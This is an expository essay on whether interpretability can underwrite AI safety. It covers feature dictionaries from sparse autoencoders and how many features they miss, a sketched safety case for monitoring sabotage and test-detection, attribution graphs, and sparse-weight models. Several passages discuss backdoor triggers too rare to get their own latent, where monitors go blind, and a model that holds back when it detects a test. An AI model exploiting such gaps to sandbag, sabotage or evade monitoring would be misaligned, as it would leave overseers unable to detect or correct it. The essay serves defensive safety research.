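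This is the best case for reading a model's internals. The concepts a model uses for deliberate, multi-step reasoning are the ones a safety plan would most want to see, and they come out as ordinary words. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the lens when the model's output did not mention them. Because these concepts account for a low share of the variance, reconstruction error may not show how well a tool captures them. A tool that rebuilds most of an activation could still do badly on the small part that guides a decision, and a tool that rebuilds less of it could do well on that part.

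Much of the model's behaviour bypasses this readable part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In a similar experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no number appeared in the lens. The count appeared only when a question required it. A harmful habit that worked this automatically could leave no trace in the J-space.

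The lens has gaps even for deliberate reasoning. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so concepts that take several tokens are hard to see, and the output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers tried to replace one concept with another across sixteen kinds of question, such as exchanging France for China in questions about capitals and languages. Of 192 attempts, 76 succeeded, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. The swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens's directions for number words do not match the ones the model uses.

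### Scale and training

Whether larger models are easier or harder to read depends on the property. The readable part seems to hold up or improve with size. Swapping hidden intermediate concepts succeeded on 54 per cent of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models Gurnee and colleagues tested, and on 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were also better at holding a concept in the J-space when instructed to think about it while copying unrelated text.

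Representations seem to become less stable over a conversation as models get larger. Lampinen and colleagues found somewhat weaker reversals in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and little change in the 4-billion version. They connect this with larger models generally adapting more readily to their context, which is part of what makes them useful. If they are right, it will be difficult to remove the drift without also removing some of that ability.

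Agreement between seeds is harder to compare across model sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap for Llama 3 8B than for smaller models, but they also gave it larger dictionaries, which reduce overlap even within the same model. The evidence on reconstruction error comes from models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, a range too narrow to establish a trend with model size.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, is now a large part of training, but its effect on legibility is mostly unmeasured. Much of the evidence on seeds and dictionary sizes comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, which were not trained this way. The closest evidence is a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues between a model that had only learned to predict text and the same model after post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant and usually includes reinforcement learning. After post-training,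 the assistant's reactions to a message, such as concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. This shows that the contents of the readable part changed, but not whether the rest became more or less linear, or how much of the change was due to reinforcement learning.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that developers can use training to change the readable part. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even without an interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Deleting those representations largely undid the improvement. This supports the claim that the readable part guides behaviour. It also means that training a model on how it describes its own reasoning changes the representations an auditor would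 later inspect.

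## Listing every feature and checking each one

The most ambitious proposed use for a list of a model's features is to prove that the model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive the people it works for. The plan, which researchers call enumerative safety, is to list every feature, check each one, and conclude that none of them produces the behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues set out the plan in the strategic section of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They thought it unclear how anyone could show that a model will never deceive or manipulate, and saw being able to list all of its features as a promising tool. One of them, Chris Olah, returned to the idea in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He called it a "north star" for his team's research and also a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

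### Why the argument needs a list

Machine learning normally measures average performance over a distribution of inputs. Olah points out that "this model will never lie" is instead a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any the developers tried. Testing alone cannot establish this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token prompts, and no test set covers a noticeable fraction of them.

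There are too many possible prompts to check one by one, so one approach is to check the model's features instead. Suppose that everything the model does comes from its features and the connections between them, and that the list contains every feature. If no feature on the list helps to produce the harmful behaviour, then no prompt, tried or untried, can bring it out. This reasoning is valid, and it allows a long but finite check to support a conclusion about an astronomical number of prompts.

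Elhage and colleagues would like to claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that compute something together. The check can't simply look for the absence of such a feature, because a model needs to represent unsavoury behaviour in order to represent the world, as they explain in a footnote. A model without any feature for deception would struggle with detective novels and fraud cases. Checking circuits is much more work than checking single features, since a list of 12 million features has about 72 trillion pairs.

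Olah hopes that features come in families, which would make such numbers manageable. Some language models, for instance, seem to have neurons of the form "token X in language Y", so one rule describes many of them. If dangerous features belonged to families, an auditor could check the rule instead of every member. The evidence for such families comes mostly from image models.

Developers could also try to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. The features would then be the neurons, so listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage and colleagues easily removed superposition from their toy networks by adding a penalty on neuron activity, but the networks' predictions got worse. They expected the loss in performance to be large in a real language model, where many features are extremely sparse. For example, language models contain information about people of modest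 fame, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. So most of the effort has gone into finding the features after training.

### From a dictionary to a verdict

The first step is to decompose the activations at every layer, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Because SAEs can find only linear, sparse representations, the model's features must take that form. Each feature must also be in a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes cross-layer superposition, in which training spreads a feature over several layers because nothing forces it into one. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are spread out this way. An SAE trained on one layer cannot properly interpret a feature that later layers partly represent.

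Labelling comes next and requires features that people can name. People can't label millions of latents by hand, so another language model describes each one from texts that activate it. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, warns that labels taken from the strongest examples give a false sense of security. For example, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has nothing to do with the bridge.

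Ambiguous words can also lead to incomplete labels. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined latents that are active on words with two meanings. Depending on the layer, between 18 and 33 per cent of them responded about equally strongly to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. Such a latent may detect the word itself well, but if the labelling model sees examples of only one meaning, it will describe the latent as responding to that meaning alone.

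An auditor then has to mark the dangerous entries. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Asking the model about itself also activated latents for entrapment and for artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, which might only reflect science fiction in its training data. Each mark also has to be right in every context. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals in a factuality direction, which show how a mark could become wrong partway through a conversation.

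Finally, the auditor has to show that the marked entries do not drive harmful behaviour, which requires changing them and watching what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the scam-email latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Researchers can also set a feature to zero. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) uses this to score features that make a model refuse harmful requests. It takes the refused prompts on which a feature is active, sets the feature to zero while the model answers, and scores the feature by the fraction of refusals that become compliance.

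A high score is good evidence that a feature matters, but a score of zero is hard to interpret. Suppose two features can each cause a refusal without the other. Turning off either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though together they control the outcome. An auditor testing for harmful behaviour one feature at a time would dismiss both. The score also depends on which prompts the researchers chose, so at this step a claim about every possible input rests on a sample of inputs.

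Missing coverage is the worst of these shortfalls because no later step can correct it. An intervention may expose a wrong label on a latent, but nobody labels, marks or intervenes on a feature that is not on the list. If a model has a million features and the list contains 99 per cent of them, 10,000 go unchecked, and the auditor cannot conclude that none of the million is dangerous, however carefully the rest were checked. Partial dictionaries remain useful for finding leads, because any dangerous feature the auditor does find still counts.

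### What the 34-million-latent dictionary missed

The best-documented attempt at a large inventory is still Templeton and colleagues' 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on one middle layer of the model. Some latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
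|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage on families of concepts with known members, such as the London boroughs. They gave the model a prompt naming one member, took the five latents most active on the last token, had Claude describe each latent, and asked a person whether any description specifically picked out that member. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

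Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in that one layer, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 12 million live latents would be about 1.2 per cent of a billion. That figure of a billion is a guess, though, and rests on the assumption that concepts can be counted.

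An SAE can capture a concept without having a latent for it. For example, an SAE with no latent for New York City could still reconstruct the activation well by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. This is a problem for enumeration because no entry on the list would name the city.

### Why rare features go missing first

Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries nearly always had a latent for common concepts and usually lacked one for rare concepts. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each name occurred in text with whether the dictionary had a latent for it. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live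 latents, or roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary.

The training loss explains the pattern, because a latent lowers the average reconstruction error by the error it removes when active multiplied by how often it is active. Suppose one latent removes an error of 0.1 on one token in 10,000, and another removes an error of 1 on one token in 10 million. The common one lowers the average error per token by 0.00001 and the rare one by 0.0000001, a hundred times less, although the rare one removes ten times as much error when active. Training therefore tends to add latents for finer distinctions among common things before it adds them for rare things. This fits the results for San Francisco, which had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while two fifths of the London boroughs had none.

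Scaling up helps, but it takes far more computing power. By the rule above, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest of the three. If an SAE must see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow by the same factor. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold for a single layer. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model itself, and called this untenable without more efficient algorithms.

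A dangerous feature that is rare in text can still cause harm once many people use a model. If users sent it 100 billion tokens a day, a feature active on one token in a billion would be active about 100 times a day. Some dangerous features may be common, since a general intention to mislead could show up in many situations. But enumeration was also supposed to rule out responses to a particular trigger, such as a date or a phrase that someone planted in the training data, and those may be as rare as anything the model has learned.

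### Estimating how many features are left

Ecologists who cannot count all the fish in a lake use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and make a second catch later. If 30 per cent of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about 30 per cent of the population. Two SAEs trained on the same activations look like two catches. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it uses the figure that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, where dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent of them across random seeds. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ latents in the dictionaries and *m* in common, the estimated total is

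$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{131{,}000 \times 131{,}000}{39{,}300} \approx 437{,}000$$

The two dictionaries together contain about 223,000 distinct latents, so on this estimate about 214,000 features, or 49 per cent, are in neither. Such a number would be very useful to an auditor, who would then know how many features the dictionaries miss.

The capture-recapture estimate assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found, but some are easier to find than others. Suppose every SAE finds the same 30,000 common features and fills its other 101,000 latents with features drawn at random from a pool of rare ones. For the total overlap to be 39,300, the SAEs must share 9,300 rare features, which requires a pool of about 1.1 million. The total would then be about 1.13 million features instead of 437,000. If all 39,300 shared latents were common features that every SAE finds, the overlap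 would set no upper limit on the total.

A deeper problem is that a fish is the same fish in both catches, whereas nobody has shown that latents correspond to fixed units. The estimated number of features therefore depends on the rule researchers use to decide when two latents are the same. A stricter rule than Paulo and Belrose's that reduced the overlap to 15 per cent would give an estimate of 873,000, and a looser one that raised it to 60 per cent would give 218,000.

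Comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests the assumption directly. If there were a fixed population of features, all equally easy to find, a dictionary twice as large would contain twice the share of them, and two such dictionaries would overlap more. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less. Artificial data from Gerasimov and colleagues, where the true answer is known, also count against the assumption. Latents for twenty features that shared a plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. If each run gave those features twenty latents, the capture-recapture estimate would be eighty features, four times too many. Arbitrary division therefore pushes the estimate up, while unequal frequency pushes it down. An auditor who doesn't know the size of either effect cannot treat 437,000 even as a lower bound.

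### Knowledge without a part that stands for it

Finding every feature is difficult, and Lewis Smith objects that even a complete list might leave out some of what a model knows, because no feature may represent it. He calls such knowledge tacit and contrasts it with explicit representation, where some part of the system stands for the thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price.

The argument for tacit knowledge starts from a regress. Suppose we explain how a chess player chooses a move by saying that the player pictures the board. The player still has to choose a move on the imagined board. If every step consulted another representation, the explanation would never end, so some part of the system must respond in the right way without consulting one. A network might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of heuristics that together produce only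 legal knight moves, without any of them stating the rule.

In Smith's AlphaZero example, the program's neural network evaluates positions, and some of its information about their strength can be read from it. A variable presumably records which move the program chose. But the reason for the choice lies in the search as a whole and may not be represented in any one place. Smith chose the example because classical arguments about dangerous AI concern this kind of planning towards a goal.

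The objection also applies to the missing London boroughs, from which Templeton and colleagues inferred that the model contains many more features than they had found. Smith points out that inferring a feature from the model's ability to state a fact assumes that all knowledge is explicit. Some of the missing boroughs may have directions that a larger dictionary would pick up. Others may be combinations of directions already on the list, or the product of circuits with no direction of their own. Nobody can tell from a missing latent which explanation applies, and a larger dictionary would help only with the first.

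One reply is that language models do not contain AlphaZero's search procedure, and Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights. He uses AlphaZero to show that tacit knowledge is possible, not that it is common. This reply limits how far the example applies but does not answer the regress argument, which applies to any system.

A better reply is that a tacit process still operates on things it represents explicitly. AlphaZero has to represent each position it considers, so an observer could follow what it was examining even if it did not represent its reasons. The experiments of Gurnee and colleagues suggest that something similar holds for multi-step reasoning in Claude models, where unstated intermediate concepts appeared as readable words. An observer might therefore recognise a harmful plan from its steps as it develops, which supports monitoring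 a model while it runs. This gives little support to checking a catalogue of features in advance, because each step of a harmful plan may be an ordinary concept that also appears in harmless plans.

Defenders of enumeration can also reply that Elhage and colleagues wanted to make claims about circuits, and that some circuit must carry out any rule the model follows, even if no feature represents it. I think this is right, but it requires defenders to explain the model's computation, which is a far larger task than listing its features. Smith suspects that circuits are the basic objects and features are a byproduct of some of them, which reverses the usual view. If so, a complete list of features would be the wrong starting point even for the claim about circuits.

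### A safety case that does not claim completeness

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models, one of which relies on interpretability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The interpretability sketch is about a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its tests and monitoring. All the evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic judged that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

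The imagined developers train dictionaries on every layer and list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. To find matching latents, they use a weaker model, one that none of their sabotage tests flagged, to label every latent. They also check which latents activate when they instruct or steer the stronger model to misbehave. They then sort the results by hand. When a latent of moderate concern, such as deception, activates, they notify the user and, with permission, keep a log. When a latent of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, activates, they end the session. If high-concern latents activate more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model.

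Another measure checks whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. The developers find latents related to whether the model treats a statement as true, and steer them so that it treats the claim that nobody is monitoring it as true. If the model then performs no better on tests of dangerous abilities, and doesn't misbehave when given a tempting opportunity, it was probably not holding back. The developers also never train the model on the latents they monitor, since that could teach it to avoid activating them.

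Unlike full enumeration, this argument claims only that dangerous reasoning will activate at least one flagged latent. It does not assume that latents are the model's real units or that the dictionary lists them all. The argument can therefore hold even if a trigger is missing from the dictionary, as long as the behaviour it sets off draws on concepts that are present. For example, a model with a secret trigger phrase might still use its ordinary representation of deceiving someone. Whether it would is an empirical question, and Gurnee and colleagues found that models do some things, such as continuing a text in Spanish, without using the part of the activations that is easiest to read.

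The sketch tests the claim on three model organisms. Whenever one misbehaves, at least one flagged latent must be active, and switching off the flagged latents must prevent the misbehaviour. Even if the three were a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, three successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Thirty successes would lower that limit to about 10 per cent. Model organisms are not a random sample, however, because people build them and real misalignment may arise differently. In a further test, a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team tries to catch them, but Anthropic notes that it is unclear how many rounds the blue team may lose and still claim success.

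The sketch has a separate step for missing features. The developers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, and how many occurrences an SAE needs to learn a feature. Suppose a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and an SAE needs 100 occurrences. A random tenth of the training data then contains about 100 backdoor examples, so the developers must train the SAE on at least a tenth of the data. Anthropic reasons that deliberate backdoors probably need fewer examples than misalignment that arises naturally, so an SAE that can learn features for backdoors should also learn features for natural misalignment.

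If a backdoor takes only 50 examples, even the full training data contains too few for the SAE to learn the trigger. Even with enough data, the SAE may have too few latents. If the 1,000 examples lie in 10 trillion tokens, the trigger occurs once in 10 billion tokens, and by the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet a dictionary would need about 10 billion live latents to give it one of its own. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments might not yield practical numbers.

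Parts of this plan still work when some latents are missing. Each latent of concern gives the monitor another chance to detect a problem, and losing one means missing only the cases that it alone would have detected. Alarms stay useful as long as people can investigate them, although a latent for harmful plans may also respond when the model writes dialogue for Voldemort, one of Anthropic's own examples. The absence of alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Suppose the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of detecting sabotage in any one session, and the sabotage takes 20 sessions. If the chances are independent, the monitor has about a 99 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But if the dictionary lacks the relevant feature, the monitor will miss the sabotage in every session.

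### Most concepts, most of the time

Amodei describes a more modest aim, a "brain scan" that is highly likely to identify a wide range of problems. Developers would use it alongside other methods, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei writes that progress is not all-or-nothing, which is correct for this aim. A scan that finds 70 per cent of problems is better than one that finds 50 per cent, and neither requires a complete list of features.

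Developers can also measure part of the shortfall, because the London borough test works for any family of concepts that people can list in advance. An auditor could list a few hundred concepts related to fraud or sabotage, prompt the model with each, and count how many have a specifically matching latent. A result of 60 per cent would estimate the chance that the dictionary covers another concept of the same kind and frequency. The estimate would not extend to concepts that nobody thought to list, which Elhage and colleagues hoped enumeration would catch.

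The average also hides how a clean scan changes the mix of remaining risks. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that a model has a serious problem involving common features, which a scan finds 90 per cent of the time, and a 2 per cent chance that it has one involving a rare trigger, which the scan finds 5 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume that it never has both. A clean scan substantially lowers the total risk, from 10 per cent to about 2.9 per cent, but the share that comes from rare triggers rises from a fifth to about 70 per cent. A second scan with the same dictionary would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from rare triggers.

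## Explaining the model's computation in full

A list of features leaves out how the features affect one another. Two models might have identical lists, both including "this person is an inspector" and "hold something back", and differ only in whether the first feature activates the second. The more ambitious plan is therefore to explain the whole computation, from input to output. This would also cover the tacit knowledge that a list of features can miss.

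### Circuits and ablation

Researchers describe a piece of computation as a circuit, a small graph of nodes and edges within the network. A node is anything that holds a value, such as a neuron or a latent, and an edge is a connection through which one value changes another. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the running activation, so later layers can use them.

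Plausible circuits are easy to draw, so researchers test them by ablation, which means overwriting a node's value so that it no longer carries information. They test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. They test whether it is necessary by ablating only the circuit. The results can differ. For example, if a model has two mechanisms for closing brackets and either works alone, a circuit containing only the first is sufficient but not necessary.

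### Attribution graphs

The MLPs are hard to follow because their neurons are mostly polysemantic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced them with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder reads the activation that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP will add to it, so its latents can do the MLP's work. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one:

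$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read from that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU is the thresholding rule used in JumpReLU SAEs. The sum lets a single latent represent a feature in cross-layer superposition. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

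They first replaced every MLP with the transcoder at once. This "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Agreement was this low partly because the test left out easy prompts, which the original got right with more than 80 per cent confidence, and partly because errors compound from layer to layer.

To study one prompt, researchers build a local version of the model that uses transcoders. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the factors that rescale activations. These steps guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

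With these parts frozen, the influence of one node on another is linear. If the source latent has strength $a_s$ and the connection has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and a latent's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Some of these edges come from error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one token and layer. If a latent receives 1.2 from one latent, 0.4 from another and 0.4 from an error node, a fifth of its input is unexplained. The graph shows the size of this unexplained part but not what produced it, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

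In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents for saying each word's first letter in the right position. It showed little influence from "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the model attends. The method does not explain this, because a graph traces the information that attention moves between tokens but not why attention moved it.

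A full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues check the pruned graph by changing a latent in the original model and seeing whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, though they find this hard to quantify, and their published examples come from those successful cases.

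Getting readable graphs for a quarter of prompts can be enough for an investigation. If a model misbehaves on ten prompts for the same reason, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a readable graph, the chance of getting at least one is about 94 per cent. The method's failures are probably not independent, though, since it could fail on all ten if the behaviour depends on where the model attends. A graph with nothing alarming in it is much weaker evidence, because it covers a single prompt and leaves out the pruned nodes and whatever lies behind the error nodes.

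### From one prompt to the whole model

A claim about every prompt would have to rest on the weights themselves, and here superposition causes a second problem. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if two layers store features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. The triangle from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose a network only has to copy its three features from one layer to the next. The connection from feature *i* to feature *j* is the projection of one direction onto the other, so the nine connections are

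$$W^{T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three entries equal to 1 do the copying. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because the directions overlap. They serve no useful purpose, and they halve the reading when two features are active together.

An attribution graph has to explain only the latents active on each token, about a hundred, because an inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its weights. An explanation of the whole model has to deal with all the weights at once. With 30 million latents there are about 900 trillion possible pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will ultimately need billions of latents. Ameisen and colleagues examined these global weights directly and often found them less interpretable than the graphs, although they did explain the addition of small numbers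 this way.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions that could separate real weights from interference. One compares each weight with its ideal value, meaning what it would be if the network had room to store every feature separately. The other ablates each weight and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Both require too much computation to apply to all the weights of a large model. Discarding small weights takes little computation, but in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real models. Substitutes that need less computation than the two definitions, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has one, looked promising when the researchers measured how much of the model's performance the selected weights preserved. They present all of this as preliminary.

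Whether a safety argument can ignore interference weights probably depends on what it claims. Olah and colleagues think alignment research quite likely can, because training did not put these weights there to serve any purpose, but they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. If that is right, an auditor might ignore the weights when asking what a model has learned to pursue, but not when claiming that no input can make it misbehave.

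### Training a model to be readable

Since interference comes from superposition, developers could instead train a model with less superposition. Elhage and colleagues did this in toy networks by penalising neuron activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. At OpenAI, they trained small language models of roughly GPT-2's design on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, tightening this limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels (individual entries of the activation), which discouraged spreading one concept over many channels.

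To compare the sparse model with ordinary dense models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned an on-off switch for every node and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86 per cent probability on the right answer. It froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted text equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

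The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the current token, where the model predicts the closing mark.

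A second circuit determines whether a list is nested, and so whether to close it with one bracket or two. Each opening bracket produces a signal, an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model can tell a flat list from a nested one. But a nested list of 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues derived both predictions from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

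This is a strong result for the ambitious plan because the researchers predicted failures on inputs they had not tried, which they could hardly have done from a list of features. However, they chose the three circuits they examined by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The explanations also cover only what the nodes do in these tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and components that the researchers left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

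The ablation tests can also miss nodes that matter. Suppose the pruning algorithm drops a node that pushes the answer towards a single quote on half of all inputs and towards a double quote on the other half. The node's average value is zero, so the circuit does well with the node frozen there, even though the node may determine the full model's answer on any particular input. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, would expose this node because it replaces the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on some other input. It also requires that values the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Even this test would rarely expose a node that responds to a trigger found in one input in a million, because a random replacement would almost always be the node's inactive value.

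At a fixed total size, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but researchers have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights do not form blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

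Researchers tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary dense one with bridges, which are pairs of maps at each layer that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together, so that a computation could start in one model, switch to the other and still produce the dense model's answer. They then changed the quote-type channel in a sparse model and used the bridges to apply the change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

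Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. The result could support a safety case, but someone would have to choose the inputs, and the analysis would miss any mechanism that operates outside them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that large parts of even the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

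Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid training a new model. Gao and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which split an existing model's weights into a sum of simple components, ideally so that few of them matter on any one input. Olah and colleagues doubt that such a sum always describes the weights well. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension as $h = x_1 - x_2$, with only one active at a time, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. One could call this weight a single component, but Olah and colleagues think that description becomes less natural when features share a weight only partly.

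### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has set a stricter standard for explaining a model. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The task for one family is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
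|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

ARC used its analysis of the smallest network to build a perfect version by hand, which shows what full understanding would provide. The network reads two numbers, *a* and then *b*. After it reads *a*, the first neuron holds ReLU(*a*) and the second holds ReLU(−*a*), so the first minus the second always equals *a*. After it reads *b*, the neurons hold ReLU(*b* − *a*) and ReLU(*a* − *b*). The score for position 1 is the first neuron minus the second, which is *b* − *a*, and the score for position 2 is *a* − *b*. The network therefore picks position 1 exactly when *a* is smaller, for every possible pair of numbers.

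The trained network only approximates this. For some inputs it multiplies *a* and *b* by slightly different amounts, and it can give the wrong answer when the two are almost equal. ARC used the size of the mismatch to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

ARC requires an explanation to yield a "mechanistic estimate", which is an estimate of the model's accuracy derived from its structure rather than from running it on examples. ARC compares this estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, testing 1,000 random sequences gives the accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points.

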